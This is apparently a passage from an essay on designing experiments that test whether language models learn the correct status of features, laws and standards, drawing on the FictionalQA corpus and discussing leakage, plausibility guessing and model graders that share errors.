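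The main result would be how often a copy treats a feature as available after reading that it had shipped, minus how often another copy does so after reading that it was planned. Suppose these rates are 90% and 82% with the marker at the top of the document, and 90% and 35% with the marker in every sentence. The gaps are 8 and 55 points, so marking every sentence would have preserved the status far better. Slocum and colleagues' findings suggest that a marker at the top would work poorly, but this experiment would test that on plans.

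The researchers should also ask the model what each feature does. If the model can't describe `fold_rows`, its failure to recommend the function isn't evidence that it learned the function's status.

### Lessons from an invented world

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) is a corpus of fictional documents built to study how models learn facts. GPT-4o invented 100 events, outlined each one, and turned each outline into 15 documents in five styles, such as news articles and corporate manuals. It then wrote five questions about every document, for a total of 7,500.

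Many of those questions were unusable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o try each question with and without the document in the prompt. They removed the questions it could answer without the document, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036. The same filter would suit the invented library, because a question measures plausibility rather than memory if a model can guess from a feature's description that the feature was rejected.

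Two of their results bear on how to train the model. Their training mixture was 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. When invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the mixture, the models appeared to memorise the wording without learning anything they could apply elsewhere. The models also learned less from the outlines than from the varied documents, even though the outlines listed the facts more plainly. A corpus of only short changelog entries might therefore teach a model little about the library. The corpus would also need tutorials, forum posts and manuals, each with a matched version for every status.

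Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of the events and tested it on multiple-choice questions about all of them. The most important warning comes from the third they left out of training.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

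The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about, so it must have learned mostly general patterns in the invented material, such as what kind of answer tends to be right. Testing only the events in the training documents could have made the whole gain look like knowledge of those events.

Some of the answer options were also poor. A small model had picked the wrong options for each question from the answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered something. In another question, "shared suffering and humanity" counted as wrong because the listed answer was "shared suffering".

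The status experiment should therefore also ask about some features that were left out of training. If a model treats 60% of these unseen features as available, a 65% rate for planned features is only weak evidence that it learned the error from training. Using the same six statuses as answer options for every question would also avoid most problems with badly chosen options.

### What could distort the results

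An item's status can change after researchers write the answer key. *NitiBench+* therefore stores two versions of each cited section of law, one in force on the date of the court's decision and one in force on 1 September 2026. Ahmed and colleagues froze the version of the benchmark they used and plan to record later changes in a changelog. The status test needs both precautions, so that the answer to a question about an item's status on 1 December 2025 never changes and new events only add rows to the item's timeline.

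Leaked answers are harder to define. In the closed-book condition, it's fine for a model to have seen PEP 690 in training, because the test measures what the model retained, but it shouldn't have seen the test's own questions and answer key. To check for this, researchers can keep some items private and see whether models do better on the public ones. When the source is in the prompt, however, a model that remembers the item may answer correctly without reading the source, so that condition should use items newer than the model's training data. The bills dataset offers a useful precedent. For each analysed bill, it lists the models whose training cutoffs come before the earliest expert commentary on the bill, leaving out models with unpublished cutoffs.

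Models may also guess a status from how plausible something sounds. Rotating the statuses in part two removes this advantage. For real items, researchers can give the same questions to a model whose training data ended before the outcome, and measure how much better the tested model does. They should also match items with different statuses on obvious clues, which are easy to miss. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* used matched pairs with similar titles and dates, but among pairs with near-identical titles, replacements repeated much more of the old standard's summary than updates did. The researchers noticed this only after running the test, and their analysis suggests that the models treated this overlap as a sign of replacement.

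Finally, a language model used as a grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If both wrongly list an `-L` option in Python 3.12, the grader will mark that premature claim as correct. Giving the grader the official record helps only if the record is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 wrong citations when it had only the two standards to compare, but only one when it also had a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

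Two model graders can agree because they share an error, so agreement between them isn't enough to show that they grade correctly. Ahmed and colleagues had a model from a different family regrade 840 answers, and the two graders agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93). They also compared their grader with human labels on 200 answers, and it matched the labels 92.5% of the time. The two human annotators initially agreed on only 76% of the answers, and a third person settled the rest.

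The best control is to have the grader identify only which status an answer gives the feature, not whether that status is correct. A program can then compare the status with the dated key. Running the code can settle many of the indirect questions without a grader. People should check a random sample of the remaining answers without seeing the grader's decisions. Researchers can also plant answers that state a plan as fact, in the style of Bai and colleagues, and count how many the grader misses.
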